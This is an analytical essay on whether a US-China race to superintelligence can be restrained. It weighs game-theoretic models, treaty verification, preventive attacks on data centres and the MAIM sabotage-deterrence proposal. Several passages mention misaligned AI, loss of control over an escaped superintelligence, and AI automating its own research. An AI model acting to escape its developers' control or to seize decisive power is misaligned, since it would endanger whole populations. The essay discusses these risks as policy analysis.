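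If the cost is fixed, the premise makes restraint harder, which is the opposite of what Katzke and Futerman want. They argue that the cost doesn't stay fixed, because an AI powerful enough to dominate the world is also more dangerous to build. Abraham and colleagues assume the cost and the rewards are independent, but list this among the assumptions that could change the result.

If the rival has already accelerated, a country bears c whatever it does, so it always does better to accelerate too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this idea further with a winner-takes-all race in which the catastrophe appears identically in every player's payoff. It therefore cancels out of the decision whether to wait or deploy, and deters nobody, however large it is. This requires that a player's own decision not affect its exposure to the catastrophe. That might be true of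 a small country while two much larger ones race. It is much less plausible for the United States or China, since either could reduce the danger considerably by slowing down if the other did the same.

Real governments can revise their policies, so Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds, with some chance in each that AGI arrives and the game ends. In one strategy, both countries keep to the baseline pace until one breaks the agreement, and then both accelerate permanently. If AGI seems far off, this threat can sustain cooperation, provided that both countries do better in the meantime under joint caution than under joint acceleration. If AGI could arrive in the next round, there may be no later rounds in which to punish cheating, and the prize for winning matters more. Governments that wait for clear evidence that AGI is close may therefore find it harder to agree on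 restraint than they would have earlier.

Repeated play is less helpful in Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication. Root starts with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but the two end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that come from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the competition worse. Conditions that could support cooperation appear once the model includes existential and systemic risks that both countries share and that build up over time, such as misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation. This is awkward for a case that rests on national security alone, because the weapons that might give one side a decisive advantage intensify the competition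 in this model.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, explains why fear of a rival matters so much. It models competitors who can cut back on safety to improve their chances of winning. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the model, each competitor's capability is how fast it could develop the technology if it took no precautions. A disaster is worth zero to everyone. Each competitor also has a level of "enmity" from 0 to 1, where 1 means it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Each has a reason to cut its safety, and doing so encourages the others to cut theirs. Katzke and Futerman's realist state, which sees no difference between subjugation and extinction, has an enmity of 1.

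Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) built on this work in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, to ask when two states would both pause. A state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe. They vary the gap in capability between the states, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build one. Both states pause if the harm is great enough and race if it is small. In between, the result can be either a trust dilemma or a situation in which the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the weaker state races in the hope of overtaking it. Racing is most tempting when the states' capabilities are almost equal.

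Roussel and colleagues find that a smaller winner's advantage leaves more room for a stable pause because, they explain, the harm from losing control doesn't have to be as great to outweigh the temptation to win. As in the RAND model, the winner's advantage and the harm from losing control vary separately, so the result doesn't refute Katzke and Futerman. It does mean that anyone who uses the premise of a decisive advantage to persuade governments to hold back must also persuade them that the danger of losing control is correspondingly large.

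*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives an idea of how large the risk must be for restraint to be rational. If both players are always safe, each gets 59. If only one is safe, that player gets 5.4, while the unsafe player gets 121.6 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. If both are unsafe, each gets 68 multiplied by that chance. With these payoffs, both players should be unsafe if the risk of disaster is below about 51.5%. Between 51.5% and 92.1%, they are in a trust dilemma, where each should be safe only if the other is. Above 92.1%, a player should be safe even if the other isn't, because losing is better than joining such a dangerous race. Katzke and Futerman's realist state would still race an unsafe rival at that level of risk, because it values losing at zero and so prefers any chance of surviving a race, however small.

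These thresholds come from one set of invented payoffs, but the same pattern appears in a much more general model, Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. If the leading firm's capabilities exceed the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When this risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the main kind studied in the paper. At intermediate levels, the firms might either race or pace themselves, and at high levels pacing is the only such equilibrium. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety improves faster or the firms are more patient.

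No firm in this model gains a decisive strategic advantage. A firm's profits rise gradually with its own capabilities and fall with its rival's, but fear of a shared disaster can still hold both firms back. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. But a government has more to fear from falling behind than a firm does, because a rival government might conquer it.

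### Could anyone verify a treaty?

If the United States and China are in a trust dilemma, each needs evidence that the other is holding back. Katzke and Futerman draw on *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), in which Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that countries sign so few arms treaties, even though arms races are expensive, because of a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a country is complying, but what they see might also help their own government attack it. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base contains no banned missiles may learn what it does contain. If inspection would reveal too much, both countries may prefer to keep paying for the arms race.

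The problem is worse for dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe proposed two tests in 2023. The first is whether inspectors can distinguish military from civilian uses, because if they can't, they need to look more closely. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into a country's armed forces and economy, because the more places it appears, the more secrets inspectors will come across. Nuclear power does fairly well on the second test, since inspectors who visit a reactor learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

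Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general fails both tests, but think superintelligence would pass. A project to build it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and specialised chips that inspectors can identify. Since superintelligence does not yet exist, no army or industry depends on it. Countries could protect many of their secrets by keeping the computers that train the most advanced systems away from those that run military AI. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on the chips could provide further checks.

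Vaynman and Volpe are far more pessimistic in their chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses look almost identical and the technology is used throughout both sectors. To verify limits on large general-purpose models, inspectors would probably need access to algorithms, training data and plans for their use, which no great power would want to reveal. They expect attempts to control AI itself to fail, and propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel to set standards, such as separate hardware for military systems, that would keep military and civilian AI distinguishable.

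Part of this disagreement comes from different expectations about the technology. Vaynman and Volpe expect AGI to spread through the whole economy, like electricity, and the major powers to reach each milestone at about the same time. Katzke and Futerman envision a single enormous project that would let one country dominate the rest. If they are right about the stakes, governments should be willing to expose many lesser secrets to prevent a rival from gaining that dominance.

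But a treaty would have to stop the project before superintelligence existed, when it might look much like ordinary commercial AI. A company could use the same buildings, chips and engineers to train its next product or to attempt an intelligence explosion, and a satellite photograph of the data centre wouldn't show which it was doing. A treaty could avoid judging intentions by limiting the computing power anyone used for training, but inspectors would then have to monitor some of the most valuable commercial facilities in both countries. Katzke and Futerman's case for verification is strongest for a dedicated government project in the desert, and weaker for a company that ends up building superintelligence through its normal business.

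As Katzke and Futerman recognise, progress in algorithms would make inspection even harder. If the computing power needed for a given system halved every year, a project that requires a million chips now would require about 31,000 in five years. The limit on computing power would have to keep falling, which would bring more ordinary data centres under inspection and expose more secrets.

How much this matters depends on how sure each side must be that the other is complying. Suppose American officials think there is a 70% chance that China will comply with a treaty, and inspections would catch 90% of secret projects. If the inspectors find nothing, the officials can be about 96% sure that China is complying. If better algorithms made projects easier to hide and inspections caught only half of them, the officials could be only about 82% sure. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, the United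 States needs to be just 11% sure, so it would hold back in both cases. In their example of a country on the verge of superintelligence, the threshold is 90%, so the United States would hold back in the first case and race in the second.

Inspectors also have to find a violation in time. Fudenberg and Koh consider what happens when firms can hide their latest capabilities until they deploy them. The longer the capabilities stay hidden, the larger the lead a firm can build before its competitor responds, and the harder it is to sustain pacing. In an ordinary arms race, a country that discovers cheating late can usually start building weapons of its own. If superintelligence brought a sudden and decisive advantage, a country that found out a few months late might have no chance to catch up. A treaty would therefore need inspections that could detect a project while there was still time to stop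 it.

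## How does the premise make sabotage and war more likely?

If inspectors or spies do find a superintelligence project while there is still time to stop it, a rival government can protest, speed up its own research or try to stop the project by force. If it believes the project will give the other country a decisive strategic advantage, force may look like the least bad choice. Such an attack would be preventive, meaning that it aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, whereas a pre-emptive attack answers an attack that seems imminent. Katzke and Futerman call the strikes they fear "preemptive", but most would be preventive, since the country building the system might have no plan to attack anyone.

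### Why a promise may not be enough

War is so destructive that two governments should almost always be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that they sometimes fight anyway because each side knows things the other does not and has reasons to bluff. Another of his explanations is the commitment problem. A rising state may sincerely offer to respect another state's interests, but nothing will hold it to the offer once it is stronger. The other state knows this and may decide to fight while it still has a chance.

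Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large and rapid shifts in power can lead to war. A rising state can offer concessions to avoid war, but it can hand over only what is in dispute today. If its rival expects to lose more than that in the future, no concession will be big enough.

A decisive strategic advantage would be about as large a shift in power as anyone can imagine, and this is the weakness in the deal that Aschenbrenner wants to offer China. Countries usually make their promises believable through treaties, allies or the threat of retaliation, but nobody could punish an unbeatable United States for breaking its word. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might itself help countries make binding commitments, but the temptation to attack arises before AGI exists.

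### A worked example

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not an estimate. Two states are in dispute over something worth 1 a period, such as influence over a region. The discount factor is 0.9, which means that each state values something next period at 90% of what it would be worth now. Holding the whole stake forever is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. The declining state has a 0.4 chance of winning a war now. The war would cost it 1, and the winner would keep the stake permanently. Fighting now is worth

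0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3

If the declining state waits, its rival can offer it at most the whole stake for this period, which is worth 1. The declining state's share in later periods depends on how far the balance of power shifts. If the rival becomes unbeatable, it has no need to concede anything more, so waiting is worth at most 1 in total and the declining state does better to fight.

But suppose its chance of winning falls only to 0.35. By fighting next period it could get 0.35 × 10 − 1, or 2.5, so the rival would have to leave it at least that much to keep the peace. Waiting is then worth

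1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.25

and the declining state waits. The dividing line is a future chance of about 0.32. A sudden loss of eight percentage points would therefore be enough to cause a war in this example, even though it would leave the rival far from unbeatable. When war is cheap, a decisive strategic advantage is more than the argument needs.

War between nuclear powers would do heavy damage. If the damage to the declining state is 5, fighting now is worth 4 − 5, or −1, and the state would rather give in. Once the damage is above 3, no shift in power makes fighting worthwhile, because fighting is worth less than 1, while waiting is worth at least 1 even if the rival becomes unbeatable.

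The declining state might still try sabotage. Suppose a cyberattack would freeze the balance of power, and the state would then keep a share of the stake that matched its strength, 0.4 a period or 4 in total. If there is a 10% chance that the cyberattack sets off the costly war, it is worth

0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−1) = 3.5

This is much better than waiting for the rival to become unbeatable. Even if sabotage worked only half the time and otherwise left the state no better off than waiting, it would still be worth 2.15. The premise gives the declining state a reason to attack, and it has reason to choose sabotage over open war because of nuclear weapons.

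One act of sabotage is unlikely to stop an AI project for long, because engineers repair the damage and the attacker has to try again. If each attempt carried a separate 10% risk of war, five attempts would carry a total risk of about 41%. A government that considered each attempt separately could end up taking a total risk that it would have refused at the start.

### How a limited attack could spread

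Katzke and Futerman accept that an all-out attack on the United States would make little sense for China, since American retaliation would threaten it as much as an American superintelligence would. They worry more about a limited attack, in which China might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping that the United States would not start a nuclear war in response. China's official policy of never using nuclear weapons first would not rule out a cyberattack or a conventional strike. Katzke and Futerman think non-nuclear options might make an attack more likely, because the attacker could expect a milder response.

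An American president might not see such an attack as limited. If both governments believed that superintelligence would decide who ruled the world, destroying the leading project would be one of the most hostile acts China could commit. Data centres are already military targets. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States. But that conflict was already under way, so the bombing is weak evidence of whether a government would start a war over a data centre.

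Governments may also misjudge who is stronger. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted like aircraft or missiles, and that current measures of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. A country might enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already broken into its systems. Both sides could then expect to win, which is Fearon's other route to war. Rendall and colleagues add that a weaker nuclear power that was losing ground might hand launch decisions to a machine, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. A state that feared for its deterrent would have more reason to do this, and an error could then start a nuclear war that no leader had chosen.

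A limited attack seems easiest to imagine against Taiwan. American AI companies depend on the island's chips, and China claims the island as its territory. China could slow American AI without hitting American soil by blockading Taiwan or destroying its chip factories. Export controls already deny China many of the best chips, so it would lose less than the United States if the supply stopped. If AI could give a country a decisive advantage, Chinese leaders would therefore have a new reason to act against Taiwan, and American leaders would have a new reason to defend it.

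Destroying a chip factory stops future supplies, but data centres that already have their chips can keep running. The loss might be crippling if superintelligence were five years away, but it might hardly matter if superintelligence were five months away, and an attacker would then have to attack the data centres themselves. Cutting off Taiwan's chips is therefore most useful to China early on, when its leaders have the least evidence that the danger is real. Chinese leaders might also prefer to capture the factories intact, though the factories would be hard to run without foreign equipment and engineers.

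### Racing without provoking an attack

Katzke and Futerman argued that the United States could race without provoking a war if its rival were unaware, if its project were secret, or if the race were close. In terms of the worked example, each condition keeps the declining state from expecting its chances to fall sharply.

Lack of awareness is the most plausible of these at present. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the research group Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. It nonetheless expects China to follow American projects closely and doubts that American security is good enough to prevent this. Chinese leaders might therefore know a lot about a project without being alarmed by it. Their doubts could keep the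 peace for years, but would be a poor basis for a strategy because a single impressive result might change their minds, and they would then have much less time to look for a peaceful way out.

Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma about secrecy. The United States would lose its lead if its model were stolen, but preventing theft would give China more reason to attack. The most valuable thing to steal would be the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because a thief could use them to run the system without paying to develop it.

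To stop this, the United States might cut the project's computers off from the internet and watch its staff closely. Katzke and Futerman doubt this would be enough, since employees can make mistakes, take bribes or come to believe that another country should have the technology. Tight security could also put off some of the best researchers. It would probably mean gathering the whole project in a few places, which would make it easier to destroy in a single attack. Spreading it across many sites would protect it better against bombs but give spies more people and buildings to target.

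In a close race, the United States would not have the lead it was racing to get, and the race might not stay close. If one side began an intelligence explosion a month before the other, a government that had felt secure for years could suddenly become the declining state.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

Burdette and Demelash (2025) gave the most careful answer so far in a working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They considered AGI rather than superintelligence and asked what the political consequences would be if technical progress continued quickly. They judged the absolute probability of war to be low, and found that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

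RAND later published a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. It keeps both conclusions, but its abstract refers to "preventive attacks" and "preventive military action" instead of preventive war. The change is sensible, because a state could bomb a data centre without starting a war, and a low probability of war does not rule out a campaign of smaller attacks.

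The framework has four main variables, as Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, describes it. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and *Import AI* is his newsletter. The variables are:

- what kind of shift in power the state expects, including how large, fast and lasting it would be
- how well the available ways of stopping it would work
- what those methods would cost
- whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable, either through war or because the rival will make extreme demands once it is stronger

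A decisive strategic advantage affects the first variable most directly, but it also affects the last, because a state that expects a rival to become all-powerful may assume that it will eventually face demands it cannot accept. The risk could remain low even if leaders accepted the premise, because of the other two variables. Leaders might be convinced that a rival was about to dominate the world but see no attack that would both prevent this and have consequences they could bear.

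The finding about monopolies is less intuitive, since the usual fear is that China will attack before the United States builds AGI. But an American government that had just won the race could be the one to attack. A country that already has AGI has seen what it can do and may have better weapons, while a country that is behind must act on a forecast from a weaker position. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns against building superintelligence, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) that being first is not enough to win, because other countries will soon have the technology too unless the first country stops them. He expects this to lead to escalation and war.

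The Manhattan Trap mainly describes the danger to the leader before it finishes building superintelligence, but the danger afterward depends on how quickly its advantage becomes decisive. If the advantage were overwhelming from the first day, a later attack by a rival would be hopeless, and the leader could perhaps stop other projects without a war. The most dangerous case may be an advantage that takes a year or two to become decisive, because the leader would have a reason to strike to protect it while rivals could still strike back.

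Analysts differ widely on the overall risk. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, expect rivals to turn to preventive sabotage. Burdette and Demelash are among the more sceptical. They disagree partly because they are predicting different things. Sabotage can be common while war remains rare, as in the worked example when war is destructive.

### What leaders believe

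According to the passages Clark quotes from the RAND study, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. An attack is less likely if AI spreads slowly through armies and economies.

Such beliefs can lead to war even if leaders do not hold them firmly. Suppose the declining state in the worked example thinks its rival will either become unbeatable next period or gain no strength. When war costs 1, the state should attack if it puts the chance of an unbeatable rival above about 26%. When war costs 5, it should not attack even if it is certain that its rival will become unbeatable. Fear of nuclear retaliation therefore protects against war better than doubt about superintelligence does.

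Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. It seems wrong to withhold information about powerful AI from leaders, but the leaders who fully grasp its importance are the most likely to consider an attack. He thinks the case for informing them is open to dispute.

This dilemma is a particular problem for anyone who wants to slow AI on national security grounds. An official who believes the whole story about superintelligence, as Futerman hopes, will also see why the other side's project might be worth bombing. Whether officials then pursue a treaty or an attack depends on which seems more likely to work. Campaigners who spread the premise before anyone has designed a way to verify a treaty may therefore increase the danger of an attack, at least for a time.

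### Evidence from games

No state has ever faced a rival on the verge of superintelligence, so researchers have asked people to imagine it. Katzke and Futerman cite *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, which reports lessons from 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising. Four or more teams play governments and technology companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Tencent, in a simulated race to advanced AI. They decide where to invest, make public and secret moves, and roll dice to determine whether some of their projects succeed.

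Losing teams regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that a trailing state may feel justified in attacking because no treaty protects its autonomy once the leader deploys the technology. This is the commitment problem again. One possible remedy is to agree in advance on what the winner may do to everyone else, but nobody could then force the winner to comply.

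The games are weak evidence about how often real states would fight. Players don't risk losing real cities, and a game that lasts an afternoon encourages bold moves before it ends. The designers also built a race to transformative AI into the rules, partly to teach players about catastrophic risks, so the results cannot show whether real governments would see such a race or believe that winning it would bring a decisive advantage. But the games can show that people who accept the premise think of attacking without much prompting.

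RAND has run a different kind of exercise, a simulated meeting of American officials. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first heard from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had approved a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company had passed a threshold it claimed was AGI and was asking for government support. A facilitator played the national security adviser, and the participants discussed what to recommend to the president.

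Participants who thought AGI would give the first country a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. Participants' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered steps that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about AI safety than about falling behind were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

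Six discussions are too few to estimate probabilities, and the participants' existing attitudes may explain both their view of AGI and their willingness to take risks. There was also no Chinese team to react to their proposals. Still, the exercise is consistent with Burdette and Demelash's point that beliefs are important, and it shows how quickly a participant who accepted the premise could come to see ordinary caution as an obstacle. The participants wanted the government to be able to check whether a claimed breakthrough was real and whether its advantages would last. Without that ability, a government would have to rely on either its own guesses or the claims of a company that was asking for money.

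### Attacks that governments considered

The history of nuclear weapons provides better evidence about real decisions. In the early 1960s, American officials debated whether to attack China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb. In July 1963, President Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev was not interested. A 1964 State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political costs and military risks of an attack. That September, President Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one the next month.

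American analysts also wrongly expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium. It used enriched uranium, which came from a different plant, so an attack on the sites that most worried the analysts might have missed the material for the bomb.

American officials did nothing as a hostile China approached its first nuclear weapon, largely because they thought they could live with a nuclear China, which would remain far weaker than the United States for many years. They rejected something close to the premise of a decisive strategic advantage. People who doubt that AI will lead to war often find this case reassuring, but it does not show what the officials would have done if they had expected China's first bomb to disarm every other country.

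The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is closer to the situation that Burdette and Demelash consider most likely to produce an attack. Some American officers and writers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build its own arsenal, but the government refused. NSC 68, a major policy paper of 1950, rejected preventive war partly on moral grounds and partly on the judgment that atomic attacks alone would not make the Soviet leadership surrender. So even a monopoly on the most powerful weapon did not look decisive to the government that had it. Superintelligence might be different, but its owner could have similar doubts about a weapon it had never used.

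Governments have not always held back. Before the First World War, some German leaders believed that Russia would soon be too strong to defeat. The historian Fritz Fischer argued that they wanted a war but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so that it would take the blame. A state worried about its rival's AI could likewise try to provoke that rival into starting a conflict over something else, and outsiders might never identify AI as the cause.

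The United States became more willing to strike first after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A RAND study for the US Air Force described how American leaders promised to act against potential enemies before those enemies attacked. In 2003, the United States invaded Iraq over weapons stockpiles that did not exist. If leaders can make that mistake about chemical weapons, which inspectors know how to look for, they could easily make it about an AI system whose abilities even its developers are unsure of.

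Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but Iraq responded with a larger and more secret effort to build nuclear weapons. An attack on an AI project might have a similar result. It could destroy buildings and chips but leave copies of the model elsewhere, researchers who knew how to rebuild it, and a government now certain that it needed to. A leader who expected this would have less reason to attack, but one who believed that even a six-month delay would decide the outcome might attack anyway.

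### Would slowing AI reduce the danger?

Sarah Kreps, in her essay in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that faster development of AGI could make relations between great powers more stable. She considers the period before anyone knows what AGI can do or who is ahead the most dangerous, because governments are then most likely to misjudge each other. Slowing AI could prolong that period.

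How strong this objection is depends on whether slowing also makes each year safer. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of war is 2% in each year of the ambiguous period. The total risk is about 10% if the period lasts five years, but about 26% if slowing extends it to fifteen. To keep the total at 10%, slowing would have to reduce the annual risk to about 0.7%. A slowdown that leaves both governments just as suspicious as before could therefore make war more likely.

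Slower progress probably lowers the annual risk, though, because it means smaller shifts in power. In the worked example where war does little damage, a fall in the declining state's chance of winning from 40% to 20% in one period is enough to make it attack. If the same fall takes four periods, with a loss of five percentage points in each, the state never does better by fighting than by waiting. It ends up just as weak, but it never stands to lose more in one period than its rival can compensate it for. Both the United States and China would have to slow down. If only the United States did, China might catch up and then pull ahead, making the United States the declining state.

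Kreps's argument is also stronger if the premise is false. If AGI turns out to be an important but ordinary technology, reaching it sooner will reassure everyone that nobody is about to rule the world. But if AGI does give one country a decisive strategic advantage, its rivals will see that they are about to lose, which is when they have most reason to attack.

Other analysts want to reduce the danger of war without slowing AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) explicitly do not seek to restrict the pace of progress. They propose that the United States concentrate on surviving the transition by building AI infrastructure that can withstand attack and developing defences against an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons. According to Clark, the RAND study on preventive attack similarly favours data centres that are dispersed,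 hardened and able to replace one another. A rival has less reason to attack a project if the attack cannot stop it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances between the great powers.

These proposals to protect American data centres challenge the national security case for slowing AI, because they offer officials who fear war a way to keep building. They work best if AI brings gradual or temporary advantages, since a rival that cannot stop the project then has less to lose by waiting. But hardening the data centres would take years. Chinese leaders who expected the advantage to be decisive would see their chance to stop the project disappearing, and would have a reason to attack before the work was finished.

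## Can the threat of sabotage hold an AI race in check?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the great powers can avoid both a race to superintelligence and a war over it if each leaves its AI projects open to sabotage by the others. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. Their recommendation is nearly the opposite of hardening data centres against attack. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

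### How the threat is supposed to work

A government that sees a rival approaching superintelligence may fear that the rival will dominate everyone else or lose control of the system. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect governments in this position to disable the rival's project before either happens. A state that understood this would not try for a monopoly, because it would expect to lose its investment.

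The sabotage would escalate in stages, from spying to covert interference with the training of AI models, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Each stage would warn the other side of the next and give it a chance to stop.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) list the measures that would keep MAIM stable. Governments would tell each other which kinds of AI development they regarded as threats and how they would respond. They would avoid protecting their own data centres so heavily that a rival saw it as a drastic escalation. In time they would also let others check what they were doing, for example by verifying where chips were and using AI to help inspect data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect MAIM to last as long as nuclear deterrence has. They want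 it to hold for some years, until states can move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement.

The threat of sabotage, like that of any preventive attack on a nuclear power, is believable only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves describe ordinary military disadvantages as "costly but bearable". A partial exception is that a state might sabotage even a trusted rival's project if it feared the builders would lose control of the system. But the escaped system would still have to be strong enough to threaten countries on the other side of the world, and a government that feared this would have the same reason to stop its own project.

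### Would China act, and would the United States back down?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang both predict that rivals will sabotage each other and recommend that they stay able to. A reader in the forum discussion of *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* complained that they kept describing what they wanted as inevitable. Oscar Delaney, who wrote the IAPS review of the debate, separates the two claims and starts with the prediction. He takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and reduces the argument to three steps:

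1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. China therefore takes action that delays American AI by at least six months.
3. The United States backs down because it does not want a world war.

Delaney gives the first step a probability of about 70%, and each of the others about 60% if the earlier steps hold. His figures imply these outcomes:

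| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects it, but does not cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States keeps racing | 17% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States backs down | 25% |

These are one analyst's guesses, but they help show how much depends on the premise. Even if China were certain to expect disempowerment, the chance that the United States would back down would rise only to 36%. For every three cases in which sabotage persuades the United States to back down, there are two in which it does not, and some of those could end in war. Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months, but by his definition of the second step, the chance of such a delay is 42%. The 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down.

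The first step depends on how far one country is ahead of the other. In an earlier article, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney noted that China was only about six months behind in 2025 and could probably steal an American model. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of a few months could become enormous once AI systems were doing the research. A comment under the article adds that stealing a model is arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap.

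Whether MAIM works also depends on how fast AI advances. Delaney points out that very fast progress could take China by surprise, while very slow progress might never give the United States a decisive lead. MAIM works best in between, when a decisive lead takes months or years to build. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections fall in that range. They also argue that Chinese officials will understand the danger, since intelligence agencies spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks even when little is at stake. That is probably true, but agencies can prepare attacks routinely, while a leader has to be convinced that the danger is real before ordering one.

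On the second step, Delaney distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage from what he calls an overwhelming one. A state with a decisive advantage would almost certainly win any conflict, but it might still suffer harm, such as lost trade or a few nuclear warheads landing on its cities. A state with an overwhelming advantage would win almost unharmed. Chinese leaders who expected the United States to gain only a decisive advantage might hope that it would leave them alone. That hope would be risky, because an American government might want to weaken China before it could catch up.

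The United States could try to reassure China by writing limits into its AI. Delaney suggests forbidding the system to help overthrow a foreign government and requiring it to block any attempt to build a successor without the same restriction. This is more likely to work than an ordinary promise, because the limits would remain in place after the United States became too strong for anyone to punish. But China would have to verify that the rules worked, and American leaders might not want to bind themselves so tightly.

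The third step depends on American politics. Most Americans would presumably prefer a settlement to a nuclear war, and a president could avoid appearing to surrender by presenting a slowdown as a response to safety concerns. China would probably have to accept limits too, since an American government would be unlikely to give in to a country that was attacking its data centres while expanding its own. But Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" with little follow-through, so American officials might think it was bluffing until the attacks became serious.

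### Knowing when to attack

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and find it weaker on most counts. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison is often unfair. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, so it needs weapons that will survive the attack and a way to tell who launched it. MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, so the saboteur doesn't need to survive a first strike, and the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

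This answers some of the objections, but a saboteur still has to know when to act. A nuclear launch is a single, unmistakable event. Wildeford and Delaney point out that progress towards superintelligence may include no such event. A country could make its AI slightly more capable each month, and no single improvement would seem worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja's proposed red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. They would treat this as clear grounds for sabotage. David Abecassis thinks that would be too late. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay that gives his own views rather than the institute's, he says a company could approach the line without aiming for it, because a model that gets better at programming will probably also get better at AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict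 what a new model will be able to do, and they can make it much more capable after its main training. If it then took only days or weeks to get from automated research to a decisive advantage, a foreign government would have almost no time to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take longer, and say that if they are wrong, governments could agree on earlier red lines. They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no one has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be.

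The example is only partly reassuring, because it is much harder to tell when AI research has become fully automatic than when a cyberattack has taken down a power grid, even if no one knows how the victim of the attack will respond. Amodei already describes AI as increasingly helping to build its successors, and this could continue for a long time without an obvious moment when human researchers were no longer needed. Two governments could honestly disagree about whether one of them had reached that point.

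A government also has to find out how far its rival has got. Jason Ross Arnold treats this as the main difficulty in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, because a sudden jump in capability could surprise a government that had not seen the work leading up to it. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular. A state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation it cannot detect, so it would need the inspections before it could make the threat that was supposed to produce them. It could threaten something else, such as targets unrelated to AI, but that would be closer to blackmail.

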